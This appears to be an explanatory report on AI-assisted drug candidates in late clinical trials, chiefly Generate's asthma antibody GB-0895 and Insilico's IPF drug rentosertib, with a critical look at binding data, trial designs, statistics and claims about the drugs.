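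GB-0895 also has competition. GSK's depemokimab, which blocks IL-5 and is injected twice a year, won US approval in December 2025 for severe asthma with raised eosinophils. Upstream Bio plans to start Phase 3 trials of verekitug, which blocks the TSLP receptor, in early 2027 with a dose every three months, according to The Biotech Times' *Upstream Bio plans dual Phase 3 trials for verekitug in 2027* (2026). GB-0895 would still be the first drug given every six months that acts on a target relevant to patients with few eosinophils.

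To work for six months, an antibody has to stay in the body for a long time. A drug's half-life is the time it takes for its level in the blood to fall by half. Tezepelumab's half-life is about 26 days, so less than 1% of a dose would remain after six months, or about seven half-lives. GB-0895 has a half-life of about 98 days, so roughly 28% would remain.

Most of this difference comes from a known technique that had nothing to do with Generate's AI. Cells absorb antibodies from the blood and destroy some of them, but a receptor called FcRn returns others to the blood. Engineers can change three amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in the stem of the Y so that FcRn binds the antibody more tightly and returns more of it. This change is called the YTE modification, and Generate describes it as clinically validated.

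The antibody also has to keep TSLP blocked when little of the drug is left. Scientists measure the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration of free antibody at which half the target is bound. A lower K_D means tighter binding. At a free antibody concentration C, the share of the target left unbound is:

unbound share = K_D / (K_D + C)

Generate measured a K_D of 0.106 picomolar (pM) for GB-0895, without the YTE modification, and 2.24 pM for tezepelumab. A picomolar is a trillionth of a mole per litre, and 0.106 pM is the "106 femtomolar" in the company's publicity. The formula then gives:

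| Free antibody | TSLP left unbound by GB-0895 | TSLP left unbound by tezepelumab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pM | 9.6% | 69% |
| 10 pM | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 pM | 0.01% | 0.2% |

GB-0895's extra strength matters mainly when antibody is scarce, as it may be in the lungs towards the end of a six-month gap between doses. When there is plenty of antibody, both drugs block nearly all the TSLP. Generate's model of the fluid that lines the lungs predicted that 300 mg of GB-0895 every 26 weeks would suppress TSLP about as well as the approved dose of tezepelumab every four weeks. The company also calculated that the YTE modification alone wouldn't be enough for this schedule. Generate hasn't compared the two drugs directly in patients.

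The "20-fold" improvement in binding is more reliable than either K_D alone, because Generate measured both antibodies with the same method. K_D values from different methods can differ widely. AJMC's *Solrikitug Shows Promise as Next-Generation Anti-TSLP Therapy in Asthma, COPD* (2025) reports a test of a rival antibody that put tezepelumab's K_D at 16.7 pM, about seven times Generate's figure.

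### How a model proposes and ranks changes

An antibody binds its target mainly with six flexible loops at each tip, which together contain about 60 amino acids. Each position could hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 60 × 19 = 1,140 ways to change a single position, about 640,000 ways to change two, and more than 10²³ ways to change ten. No laboratory could test all of these, and most would make the antibody worse.

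Companies use machine learning to decide which changes to try. The details vary, but a typical process has five steps:

1. Scientists give the model the antibody's sequence and, if possible, the three-dimensional structure of the antibody attached to its target.
2. A model that has learned from many known proteins estimates how well each amino acid would fit at each position, given its neighbours. If it gives tyrosine a probability of 0.30 at a position where the antibody now has serine, with a probability of 0.10, it favours the change by a factor of three.
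3. The model combines promising changes into complete sequences. Other models then predict how strongly each sequence will bind, and whether it will fold properly, stay dissolved and be practical to manufacture. Drug developers call these practical qualities developability.
4. The team ranks the sequences and makes the best ones in the laboratory, usually with some variety in case the predictions share the same mistake.
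5. The team measures the new antibodies and uses the results to improve the models before the next round.

The measurements are essential because two changes that each strengthen binding may interfere with each other. A model therefore can't reliably score a sequence by adding up the benefits of its separate changes.

Generate calls one pass through this loop a generation cycle, and it can measure up to billions of molecules in each cycle. Its tools include graph neural networks, which represent a protein as a network of neighbouring amino acids, and a diffusion model called Chroma, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to build a protein structure. It is unconfirmed which of these models Generate used for GB-0895.

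### An existing antibody, improved

GB-0895 was almost certainly made by improving an existing antibody rather than designed from scratch. Generate:Biomedicines distinguishes between improving an existing "reference" protein and de novo design, which has no such starting point. It credits GB-0895 to its modules for "binding affinity and developability optimization". When the company announced the Phase 3 trials in December 2025, it also called the drug "an antibody optimized using AI". The original antibody's identity is unconfirmed.

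The company says it reached its target binding strength in two generation cycles, whereas older methods would have needed several rounds of making and screening large collections of antibodies. Two cycles would be fast, but nobody has published a comparison in which another team tried to improve the same antibody without AI.

Older methods had already achieved binding this strong. In 2000 Eric Boder, Katarina Midelfort and Dane Wittrup reported an antibody fragment with a K_D of 48 femtomolar, less than half that of GB-0895, in *Directed evolution of antibody fragments with monovalent femtomolar antigen-binding affinity*. They used random mutations and repeated screening in yeast. Their target was a small dye, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that AI mostly saved Generate time and laboratory work.

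GB-0895 fits the definition of an AI-assisted drug because AI helped design the molecule, improving how tightly it binds and how practical it is to make. Earlier research supplied the target and the technique for extending the drug's half-life.

### Phase 1 results

Generate tested GB-0895 in 96 adults with mild-to-moderate asthma. In the first part, 57 people received a single dose of 10 to 1,200 mg and 23 received a placebo. In the second, 12 people received two doses of 300 or 600 mg, 12 weeks apart, and four received a placebo. The unblinded results, with data up to 26 January 2026, are in conference posters attached to Generate Biomedicines' *Form 8-K* (2026).

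The drug lasted as long as the company had hoped. Generate:Biomedicines reported a half-life of about 89 days in September 2025, and a later estimate was about 98 days. A single 300 mg dose reduced eosinophils, exhaled nitric oxide, IL-5 and IL-13 for at least six months, and higher doses didn't reduce them meaningfully more. Generate describes the reductions as similar in size to those from monthly tezepelumab, but the comparison is only a rough guide because it uses separate trials in different patients.

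Side effects were about as common with GB-0895 as with the placebo:

| | GB-0895 (69 people) | Placebo (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Serious adverse event | 1 person | 2 people |
| Reaction at the injection site | 14.5% | 14.8% |

An adverse event is any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause. The most common one was a cold. Investigators attributed none of the serious events to GB-0895, including an ankle fracture from a motorcycle accident. The results are reassuring, but 69 people are too few to reveal uncommon harms. A side effect that occurred in none of them could still affect about 4% of patients.

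The evidence that a single 300 mg dose lasts six months comes from only 13 people with asthma and 15 with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that smoking often causes. The asthma patients' disease was well controlled, so the trial could show that GB-0895 reduced signs of inflammation but not that it prevented attacks.

Most companies would answer that question, and choose a dose, in Phase 2. Generate designed its Phase 1 trial to make a separate dose-finding trial unnecessary and discussed the plan with US, European and British regulators. This was reasonable because trials of tezepelumab had already shown that blocking TSLP prevents attacks. But it means we can infer less from Benaich's claim that AI-assisted drugs are "reaching Phase 3". A drug in Phase 3 has usually shown some benefit in Phase 2, and GB-0895 hasn't been through that test.

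### The two Phase 3 trials

Generate is running two trials with the same design, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2, so that the second can confirm the results of the first. The dates below come from the American Lung Association's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents* and the association's matching page for the second trial.

| | SOLAIRIA-1 | SOLAIRIA-2 |
|---|---|---|
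| Registry number | NCT07276724 | NCT07359846 |
| Start | 3 December 2025 | 20 January 2026 |
| Expected end | 1 December 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Planned patients | 786 | 786 |
| Patients | Aged 12 to 80, severe uncontrolled asthma | Same |
| Treatment | 300 mg of GB-0895 at the start and at week 26 | Same |
| Comparator | Placebo | Same |
| Length of blinded treatment | 52 weeks | Same |
| Primary endpoint | Attacks per patient per year | Same |

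Patients must have had at least two attacks in the previous year that required steroid tablets or injections, despite regular treatment. They continue that treatment during the trial. Two-thirds receive GB-0895 and the rest receive a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who receives which.

Patients need no minimum eosinophil count to enrol. One of the main secondary endpoints is the attack rate among patients with fewer than 300 eosinophils per microlitre, for whom most existing antibodies work less well. Others include lung function, symptoms and quality of life. After the 52 weeks, patients may join an extension in which everyone can receive GB-0895.

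Generate dosed the first patient on 26 January 2026. Both trials were recruiting patients when the company published its second-quarter results on 6 August (Generate Biomedicines, 2026), and in October Benaich still listed the drug's status as recruiting. The company had set aside $300 million from its stock market listing to complete the trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Generate plans $425M IPO to bankroll antibody's phase 3 asthma trials*.

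The expected end dates look optimistic. Generate expects to finish enrolling patients by the first half of 2028, and the last patient then needs 52 weeks of treatment. To finish by the listed dates, Generate would have to enrol the last patients around the end of 2027. If enrolment continues until June 2028, the final measurements won't be available until mid-2029.

### Turning attack rates into a percentage

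The primary endpoint is a rate because some patients leave a trial early. Researchers divide the total number of attacks by the total number of years for which they followed the patients. They then compare the two groups:

reduction = (placebo rate − treated rate) / placebo rate

Tezepelumab's main Phase 3 trial, NAVIGATOR, used the same kind of endpoint. *Tezepelumab in Adults and Adolescents with Severe, Uncontrolled Asthma* (Menzies-Gow et al., 2021) reported that patients on the drug had 0.93 attacks per year and those on the placebo had 2.10. That is a 56% reduction, (2.10 − 0.93) / 2.10, or about 117 fewer attacks for every 100 patients treated for a year.

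Among patients with fewer than 300 eosinophils per microlitre, the rates were 1.02 and 1.73, a reduction of 41%. GB-0895 would have to come close to these figures for patients to get fewer injections without losing protection.

Raw counts of attacks would be misleading in the SOLAIRIA trials because the groups differ in size. About 524 of the 786 patients would receive GB-0895 and 262 the placebo. If GB-0895 worked exactly as well as tezepelumab did in NAVIGATOR, the treated group would have about 487 attacks and the placebo group about 550, even though treated patients would have fewer than half as many attacks each, on average.

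Neither trial includes tezepelumab, so the trials can't show directly which drug is better. They also can't isolate AI's contribution. If GB-0895 succeeds, the reasons will include its target, its half-life and its binding strength, and AI contributed mainly to the binding strength.

### Does better prediction improve which designs reach the laboratory?

GB-0895 is poor evidence for Benaich's claim about better predictions of molecular interactions, because its design predates the tools behind most of the recent progress. The US patent that describes the antibodies, *Antigen binding molecules targeting thymic stromal lymphopoietin (TSLP)* (Aliprantis, Costello and colleagues, 2024), dates from an application in July 2023.

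The best evidence comes from de novo design, which starts without an existing antibody. Scientists traditionally find new antibodies by immunising animals, usually mice, or by screening billions of synthetic antibodies, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. A computer can now propose thousands of new designs quickly, but making and testing each one still costs money, so the choice of which to test matters a great deal.

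Antibodies were especially difficult to design with AI because models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, were poor at modeling the flexible loops that bind to targets. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *What will be the first AI-designed drug?*, newer tools model these loops better, and progress in antibody design has followed.

A proper test of Benaich's claim compares designs chosen with better predictions against designs chosen without them. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (Bennett et al., 2023) reports such a comparison, in which filtering designs with AlphaFold 2 or a similar model raised the success rate nearly tenfold over an older, physics-based approach.

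*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025) pools laboratory results for 3,766 designed proteins tested against 15 targets. Of these designs, 11.6% bound. A score from AlphaFold 3, a newer model, was about 1.4 times as precise at identifying the successful designs as a score researchers commonly used before. Both studies support Benaich, although the second suggests that the latest improvement in choosing designs is much smaller than the first.

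Hit rates, the share of tested designs that bind, are weaker support because they also depend on how good the original designs were. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Chai Discovery (2025) reported a 16% hit rate for new antibodies, which it said was more than 100 times the rate for earlier computational methods. In November 2026, OpenAI tested proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, against five targets. About 11% bound, according to UA.News (November 2026), which summarised a report in *Nature*. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 can choose candidates alone.

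An 11% hit rate is high enough to make a practical difference. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of at least one success. At a hit rate of 0.1%, the chance would be only 2%.

In practice, successes cluster on the easier targets. Chai tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. If every target had the same 16% hit rate, testing 20 designs each would have produced at least one hit for about 97% of them, but only half had one. A method can therefore have a 16% average hit rate and still find nothing for many targets, which may include the ones that drug companies most want to reach.

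A hit is also only a starting point. Many hits bind with a K_D of around one nanomolar, nearly 10,000 times weaker than GB-0895's binding to TSLP. A company that wants a drug like GB-0895 would still have to improve the binding and check that the antibody doesn't stick to other proteins and can be manufactured.

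## What is rentosertib, and what have its trials shown?

Rentosertib is an experimental tablet for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule, so AI contributed more to rentosertib than to GB-0895. In a 12-week trial, lung capacity rose in patients on the highest dose and fell slightly in those on a placebo, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. A Phase 3 trial had started treating patients by 9 September 2026.

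### A disease with few treatments

Cells called fibroblasts repair small injuries in the lungs by making collagen and other structural material. In IPF, the fibroblasts keep making this material, so scar tissue builds up, the lungs stiffen, and breathing becomes steadily harder. "Idiopathic" means doctors don't know the cause. In the announcement of its Phase 3 trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) puts median survival after diagnosis at about two to four years.

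Doctors track the disease by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully. A patient might start with two or three litres and lose around 200 mL a year without treatment. The result also depends on how hard the patient blows. Testing standards accept two breaths in the same session that differ by as much as 150 mL, so researchers rely on averages across groups.

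US regulators approved the first two drugs for IPF, pirfenidone and nintedanib, in 2014. Both slow the loss of lung function, but many patients tolerate them poorly (Oldham, Azuma and colleagues, 2026, *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). Regulators approved a third, nerandomilast, in October 2025, but none of the three reverses the scarring.

### How AI ranked the targets

TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. In damaged lungs, several chemical signals activate fibroblasts and cause them to make more scar tissue. A number of these signals converge on TNIK, according to the review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026), so a drug that blocks it could weaken several at once. It could also cause side effects, because healthy tissues use some of the same signals.

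Insilico found TNIK with PandaOmics, software that ranks genes and proteins by how likely they are to drive a disease. PandaOmics starts from measurements of diseased tissue, such as which genes are unusually active in scarred lungs. Such a gene might cause the scarring or respond to it, so the software also uses other evidence, including the position of the gene's protein in networks of interacting proteins and information about the gene and its protein from papers, patents and trial reports.

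The team trained the models on data up to a fixed date, as the review *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024) explains. Researchers can then test whether the rankings would have picked out targets that other scientists took up later. This test is useful, but it measures whether the software can predict what researchers will study, and many of those targets turn out to be useless.

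People's choices strongly affected the ranking. They chose to look for a fibrosis target and used filters to limit the list to kinases that were new enough as targets to patent and that a small molecule could block. TNIK came first on that list, but different filters could have put another protein first. Scientists picked TNIK from the software's shortlist and then tested it in the laboratory.

TNIK was a new target for IPF drugs, but cancer researchers had studied the enzyme for years. In 2014, Kim and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that an experimental TNIK inhibitor blocked some effects of TGF-β, one of the main signals behind scarring, in lung cancer cells. AI drew scattered evidence together and put TNIK ahead of the other candidates for IPF, a disease in which drug companies had largely ignored it. In the blog post *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine's researchers describe rentosertib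 as the first targeted TNIK inhibitor to reach clinical testing.

### How AI designed the molecule

Kinases take their phosphate groups from a molecule called ATP, which fits into a pocket in the enzyme. A drug that sits in the pocket keeps ATP out. But humans have more than 500 kinases, many with similar pockets, and a drug that blocked a lot of them could be toxic.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how Insilico designed a molecule to fit the pocket in TNIK. Once researchers knew the structure of the "hinge", a strip along the pocket's edge, the AI system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid there. The molecule also has a water-repelling part to fill the deeper end of the pocket.

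The software for this step, Chemistry42, searches by trial and error. Its generative models propose structures, and other programs score each one. According to Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, the filters are effectiveness, safety and feasibility. High scores make similar structures more likely in later rounds, so the search gradually moves towards molecules that meet the requirements. Generate's search for GB-0895 was narrower because it started from an existing antibody.

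A molecule can score well simply because the scoring programs are wrong about it, so chemists have to make the highest-scoring ones and test them. Insilico says that across its programmes it synthesises about 60 to 200 molecules for each drug candidate. The chemists working on TNIK also had a crystal structure of the enzyme with a compound attached. It showed where the compound actually sat, and they used it to guide further changes.

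Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the resulting drug reduced scarring in more than one organ in animals. It worked when swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin. In a later Phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people, the drug proved safe enough to continue testing, and a separate Phase 1 trial in China had similar results. The team took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the drug candidate.

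Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist at TherapeutAix who was not involved in the work, is not convinced that AI changed the drug's chances of success much. He told Saintsing that Insilico had followed the standard industry approach to IPF, using familiar molecular pathways, datasets and preclinical models. "That industry standard has failed to produce a new therapeutic in 14 years," he said. Most of the failures came in later trials, which rentosertib had not yet entered.

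The approval of nerandomilast has since weakened the point about 14 years, but the rest of the argument still applies. If animal models are poor guides to IPF in people, a better way of choosing targets is of limited help, because the company still relies on those models to test its choice. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, says rentosertib did not come from "a conventional target and simply screening more compounds". He credits a process that began with the biology of ageing and connected TNIK to inflammation and scarring. Ren answers Cruwys on how the company chose TNIK, but not on how it tested that choice.

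### The Phase 2a trial

Insilico's first trial in patients enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 sites in China. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Seventeen patients received a placebo, and three groups of 18 received rentosertib for 12 weeks at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone could stay on it.

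The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had at least one adverse event during treatment. FVC was a secondary endpoint. The table compares the highest single dose with the placebo. The intervals for FVC come from AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

| | 60 mg once a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 17 |
| Any adverse event | 15 (83%) | 12 (71%) |
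| Completed the treatment | 12 (67%) | 15 (88%) |
| Average change in FVC | +98.4 mL | −20.3 mL |
| 95% confidence interval | 10.9 to 185.9 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 mL |

The rates of adverse events were similar enough for the trial to meet its primary endpoint. Most events were mild or moderate, and Insilico Medicine says all of them cleared up after patients stopped treatment. The most common were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function. According to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, each affected 14.8% of patients, which corresponds to eight of the 54 on rentosertib.

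The withdrawals are more worrying. A third of the patients on the highest dose did not complete the treatment. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and that four of them were also taking nintedanib. Nintedanib can harm the liver by itself, so the combination may be the problem. But many people with IPF take nintedanib, and they would have to take rentosertib for years.

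Withdrawals also make the FVC results harder to interpret. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average among those who stayed makes the drug look too good. The researchers tried to correct for this with multiple imputation, which fills in each missing measurement with plausible values based on similar patients. The method assumes that patients who left would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. Nobody can test that assumption properly with only 18 people in a group.

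The trial also measured quality of life, where the results were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported an improvement in their coughing.

### Could the difference in lung capacity be chance?

The average change at 60 mg was 118.7 mL better than on the placebo (98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7). A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for the 60 mg group lies entirely above zero, but that doesn't establish a benefit, because the interval compares patients with their own earlier measurements. To judge the drug, we need an interval for the difference between the two groups.

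We can estimate one from the published figures. Half the width of each interval measures the uncertainty in that group's average:

```
60 mg:       (185.9 − 10.9) / 2   = 87.5 mL
Placebo:     (75.6 + 116.1) / 2   = 95.9 mL
Difference:  √(87.5² + 95.9²)     ≈ 130 mL
```

The groups contain different people, so their random errors are independent and sometimes cancel out. We therefore take the square root of the sum of the squares of 87.5 and 95.9 instead of adding the two numbers. This gives an interval for the difference of 118.7 ± 130, or about −11 to 249 mL.

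The data are therefore consistent with a very large benefit, but also with none. If rentosertib had no effect, roughly 7% of such trials would show a gap at least this big in either direction. The result is encouraging for a first trial in patients and a good reason to run a larger one, but it isn't good evidence of "real clinical benefits", which is how Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, described the results to Saintsing.

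Even this estimate is probably too favourable, because the trial had three dose groups and the publicity emphasises the best one. If rentosertib did nothing and each group's average varied by chance as much as the 60 mg group's did, the best of the three would still beat the placebo by about 38 mL on average. Insilico answers that lung capacity improved more at higher doses, as we would expect if the drug works. This is a fair point but weaker than it seems, because two of the groups received the same total of 60 mg a day and the company singles out only the one that took it in a single dose.

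A single patient can also change the results substantially in groups this small. Two patients, one of them on placebo, had FVC readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so their starting values were uncertain. A 600 mL error in one placebo patient would shift that group's average by 35 mL. The researchers also analyzed the data without these two patients.

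Blood tests gave some evidence that the drug acts on scarring. At the highest dose, levels of three proteins linked to scar formation (COL1A1, MMP10 and FAP) fell, and the anti-inflammatory protein IL-10 rose. These changes were associated with improvements in FVC. But the analysis was exploratory, and a drug can change a marker of scarring without helping patients.

Another IPF drug, ziritaxestat, which had a different target, shows that early trials can mislead. In its Phase 2a trial of 23 patients, FVC rose by 8 mL on ziritaxestat over 12 weeks and fell by 87 mL on placebo. The 95 mL difference is not far from rentosertib's. Two Phase 3 trials then together enrolled 1,306 patients. Both ended early, in 2021, and the drug had not slowed the loss of lung capacity.

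Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. A gain in FVC might fade, and it could come from reduced inflammation while the scars remain. Chang Chen, one of the lead investigators for Phase 3, speaks of rentosertib's potential to "control and even reverse the progression of IPF", but FVC measurements over 12 weeks can't establish that. Zuojun Xu, who led the Phase 2a trial, was more careful when the results came out, saying that the groups were fairly small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

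### Rentosertib alongside existing drugs

In the Phase 2a trial, rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. This is Cruwys's most specific reservation, and he said he would want to explain it before starting a larger trial. The average gain at the highest dose came disproportionately from patients who took neither drug, whose FVC rose by 187.8 mL.

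Blocking TNIK may affect some of the same pathways as the older drugs, so that combining them achieves little more than either alone. The result could just as well be due to chance, because dividing 18 patients according to their other medicines leaves only a handful in each subgroup. For the same reason, the gain of 187.8 mL isn't a reliable estimate of the drug's effect in patients who take nothing else.

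Nintedanib and pirfenidone are losing patent protection and getting cheaper, so Cruwys expects that a new drug that adds nothing to them would struggle to displace them. Zhavoronkov did not reply to this directly in Saintsing's article, but he called the placebo-controlled results encouraging and said they supported further development.

When Insilico announced Phase 3 in July 2026, he told reporters that rentosertib would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat existing treatment and changed the course of the disease, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. But the trial compares rentosertib with a placebo, so it can't directly show that the drug is better than nintedanib, pirfenidone or nerandomilast.

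### The Phase 3 trial

Insilico announced the trial on 7 July 2026. The endpoint and the number of centres come from its Chinese announcement, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026).

| | Phase 3 trial |
|---|---|
| Registry numbers | NCT07687459 (US registry), CTR20262475 (Chinese registry) |
| Location | 47 centres in China |
| Planned patients | 320 |
| Treatment | Rentosertib tablets once a day for 52 weeks |
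| Comparator | Placebo |
| Primary endpoint | Yearly rate of decline in FVC |
| Main secondary endpoints | Time to first progression of the disease, how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, quality of life |
| Expected completion | Unconfirmed |

An early record in the US registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting, but Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. Recruitment must have begun by then, so Benaich was right to describe the trial as recruiting on 8 October. Each patient needs 52 weeks of treatment, so full results can't arrive before September 2027. They will probably take until 2028 or later, because the 320 patients won't all enrol at once.

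In the same release, Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate had already dosed a patient with GB-0895 in a Phase 3 trial in January, so Insilico's claim holds only for drugs in which AI helped find the target as well as design the molecule.

Like GB-0895, rentosertib has skipped Phase 2b, but with less evidence to justify it. Generate knew from tezepelumab that blocking TSLP prevents asthma attacks. Nobody has shown that blocking TNIK helps people with IPF, and the evidence for the 60 mg dose comes from 18 patients, six of whom did not complete the treatment. The Phase 3 trial therefore has to establish whether blocking TNIK works, a question companies usually try to answer at lower cost before Phase 3.

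The trial should measure the drug's effect much more precisely than Phase 2a did. If Insilico splits the patients evenly and their results vary as much as they did in Phase 2a, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups would shrink from about ±130 mL to about ±43 mL. Patients' results will probably vary more over a year than over 12 weeks, so the actual uncertainty is likely to be somewhat larger.

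For comparison, nerandomilast reduced the loss of FVC over 52 weeks by about 69 mL in three trials with 2,498 patients who had IPF or other kinds of lung fibrosis, according to *Safety and Efficacy of Nerandomilast in Patients With Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Inhaled treprostinil, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, had a larger benefit of about 111 mL in two Phase 3 trials in IPF, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Rentosertib's trial should detect a benefit the size of treprostinil's but could miss one the size of nerandomilast's.

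All three figures are averages, so they can't be used to predict how much lung capacity a drug would preserve in an individual patient. They suggest that a lasting benefit of 118.7 mL would put rentosertib among the best drugs tested for IPF, which is one more reason to expect the effect to shrink in a larger trial.

### What regulators have decided

On 29 July 2026, Insilico announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given Fast Track designation to ISM6331, the company's experimental drug for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining around the lungs. The designation does not apply to rentosertib. The announcement, reproduced in 1stOncology's *Insilico Medicine Receives FDA Fast Track Designation for ISM6331* (2026), describes it as the first Fast Track designation for any of Insilico's drugs.

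Fast Track is for drugs that could meet an unmet need in a serious disease. The company gets more frequent meetings with the FDA and may be able to submit its application in parts. The designation can speed up a review but doesn't mean the FDA has found the drug effective. ISM6331 was still in Phase 1.

The FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug designation in February 2023. This status gives companies financial incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, but it is weak evidence that a drug works. China's regulator has given rentosertib its Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which is for drugs with promising early results in patients.

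A successful Phase 3 trial might be enough for approval in China but not in the United States. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the trial "global" in a release about its nomination for the Prix Galien USA award, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of 47 centres in China. The FDA is wary of applications that rely on patients from a single country. In 2022 it turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial was entirely in China, and recommended a trial in several countries.

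Xu, Ren and colleagues list the same weakness among the Phase 2a trial's limitations, because all the patients lived in China and had similar ethnic backgrounds. Insilico has planned a separate Phase 2a trial in the United States, with 60 patients, 12 weeks of treatment and similar doses. Its results are unconfirmed.

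## Are these the only AI-assisted drugs in late trials?

No, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib has also succeeded in three Phase 3 trials, and the FDA is deciding whether to approve it. That puts it well ahead of GB-0895 and rentosertib, the two drugs Benaich counts in Phase 3. Zasocitinib's designers relied on physics simulations, so whether it counts as AI-assisted depends on the definition of AI. The number of new AI-assisted drugs that have reached Phase 3 could be one, two or at least four.

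### ENV-294

ENV-294, the third drug Benaich names, is at an earlier stage. Patients with eczema or asthma would take it by mouth once a day. Its developer, Enveda, searches for drugs among the molecules that plants and other living things make.

Plants have given us morphine and many other medicines, but searching plants for new ones is slow. An extract can contain thousands of different molecules, most of which chemists have never identified. Traditionally, they split a promising extract into parts, test each part, and repeat until they have isolated the active molecule. After months of work, they may find that the molecule is already known.

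Enveda tries to identify molecules before isolating them. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules in a sample and measures the masses of the fragments. For example, if a fragment is 18 units lighter than the whole molecule, the molecule has probably lost water, which is a clue to its structure. Many structures can produce similar fragments, so Enveda trains machine-learning models to predict a molecule's structure and properties from the whole pattern of fragments. Scientists can then choose which molecules to isolate and test.

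Enveda uses AI to help find molecules that already exist, whereas Generate and Insilico use it to design new ones. How much AI contributed to ENV-294 is unconfirmed, and so is the drug's target. Patient Worthy's *Enveda’s Oral Candidate ENV-294 Shows Early Promise in Atopic Dermatitis* (2026) reports only that the drug affects immune signals differently from current drugs.

While ENV-294 was in Phase 1, Enveda was already making the ambitious claim that it had "JAK-inhibitor-like efficacy and IL4/IL13-like safety," according to *Atopic Dermatitis First, Now Onto Asthma* (Halsey, 2025). Current treatments for moderate-to-severe eczema include JAK inhibitors and antibodies that block the immune signals IL-4 and IL-13. Patients take JAK inhibitors by mouth, but these drugs can have serious side effects. The antibodies are injected and generally safer.

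The evidence in eczema patients comes from a Phase 1b trial of nine adults, described in Indian Pharma Post's *Enveda’s experimental oral therapy shows breakthrough results in atopic dermatitis trial* (2026). "Breakthrough" is far too strong, because the size of the improvement is unconfirmed and the trial had no placebo group. Eczema gets better and worse on its own, and people tend to join trials during a bad spell, so some patients would probably have improved without the drug. Nine people are also too few to establish safety, since a side effect that none of them had could still affect more than a quarter of patients.

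PyTorchKR noticed that Benaich's web charts and final slides give different stages for the drug. Benaich's "entering Phase 2b" is correct for eczema. A copy of the US trial registry record, Tundra Space's *A Phase 2b Dose-Ranging Study to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety*, lists a Phase 2b trial that is recruiting patients, and another copy, at Syfrah, gives the start as June 2026. Phase 2b is unconfirmed for asthma, where the latest confirmed stage is Phase 2a, which Enveda (2025) announced in December 2025 along with a Phase 2a trial in eczema.

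The details of the eczema Phase 2a trial below come from ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of ENV-294 in Adults With Moderate-to-Severe Atopic Dermatitis* and PlainTrial.

| Eczema trial | Phase 1b | Phase 2a | Phase 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry number | Unconfirmed | NCT07298395 | NCT07643766 |
| Patients | 9 | 64 planned | 200 planned |
| Dose | 800 mg once a day | Once a day, amount unconfirmed | Three dose levels |
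| Comparator | None | Placebo | Placebo |
| Length of treatment | 28 days | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Start | Unconfirmed | 22 December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Status | Reported by April 2026 | Completion expected December 2026 | Recruiting |

If Enveda splits the Phase 2b patients evenly, each of the four groups will have about 50. Enveda started Phase 2b about six months before Phase 2a was due to finish, so it probably chose the three doses without the full Phase 2a results. Overlapping the trials saves time, but Enveda may have to change or abandon the larger Phase 2b trial if the Phase 2a results are disappointing.

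### Three definitions of an AI-assisted drug

Regulators have no category for AI-discovered drugs. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) explains that FDA approval records and the US trial registry don't show whether a company used AI to discover a drug. Anyone who publishes a count therefore has to choose a definition. Sherman (2026) also argues in *Beyond Language* that people wrongly treat "AI in drug discovery" as one thing.

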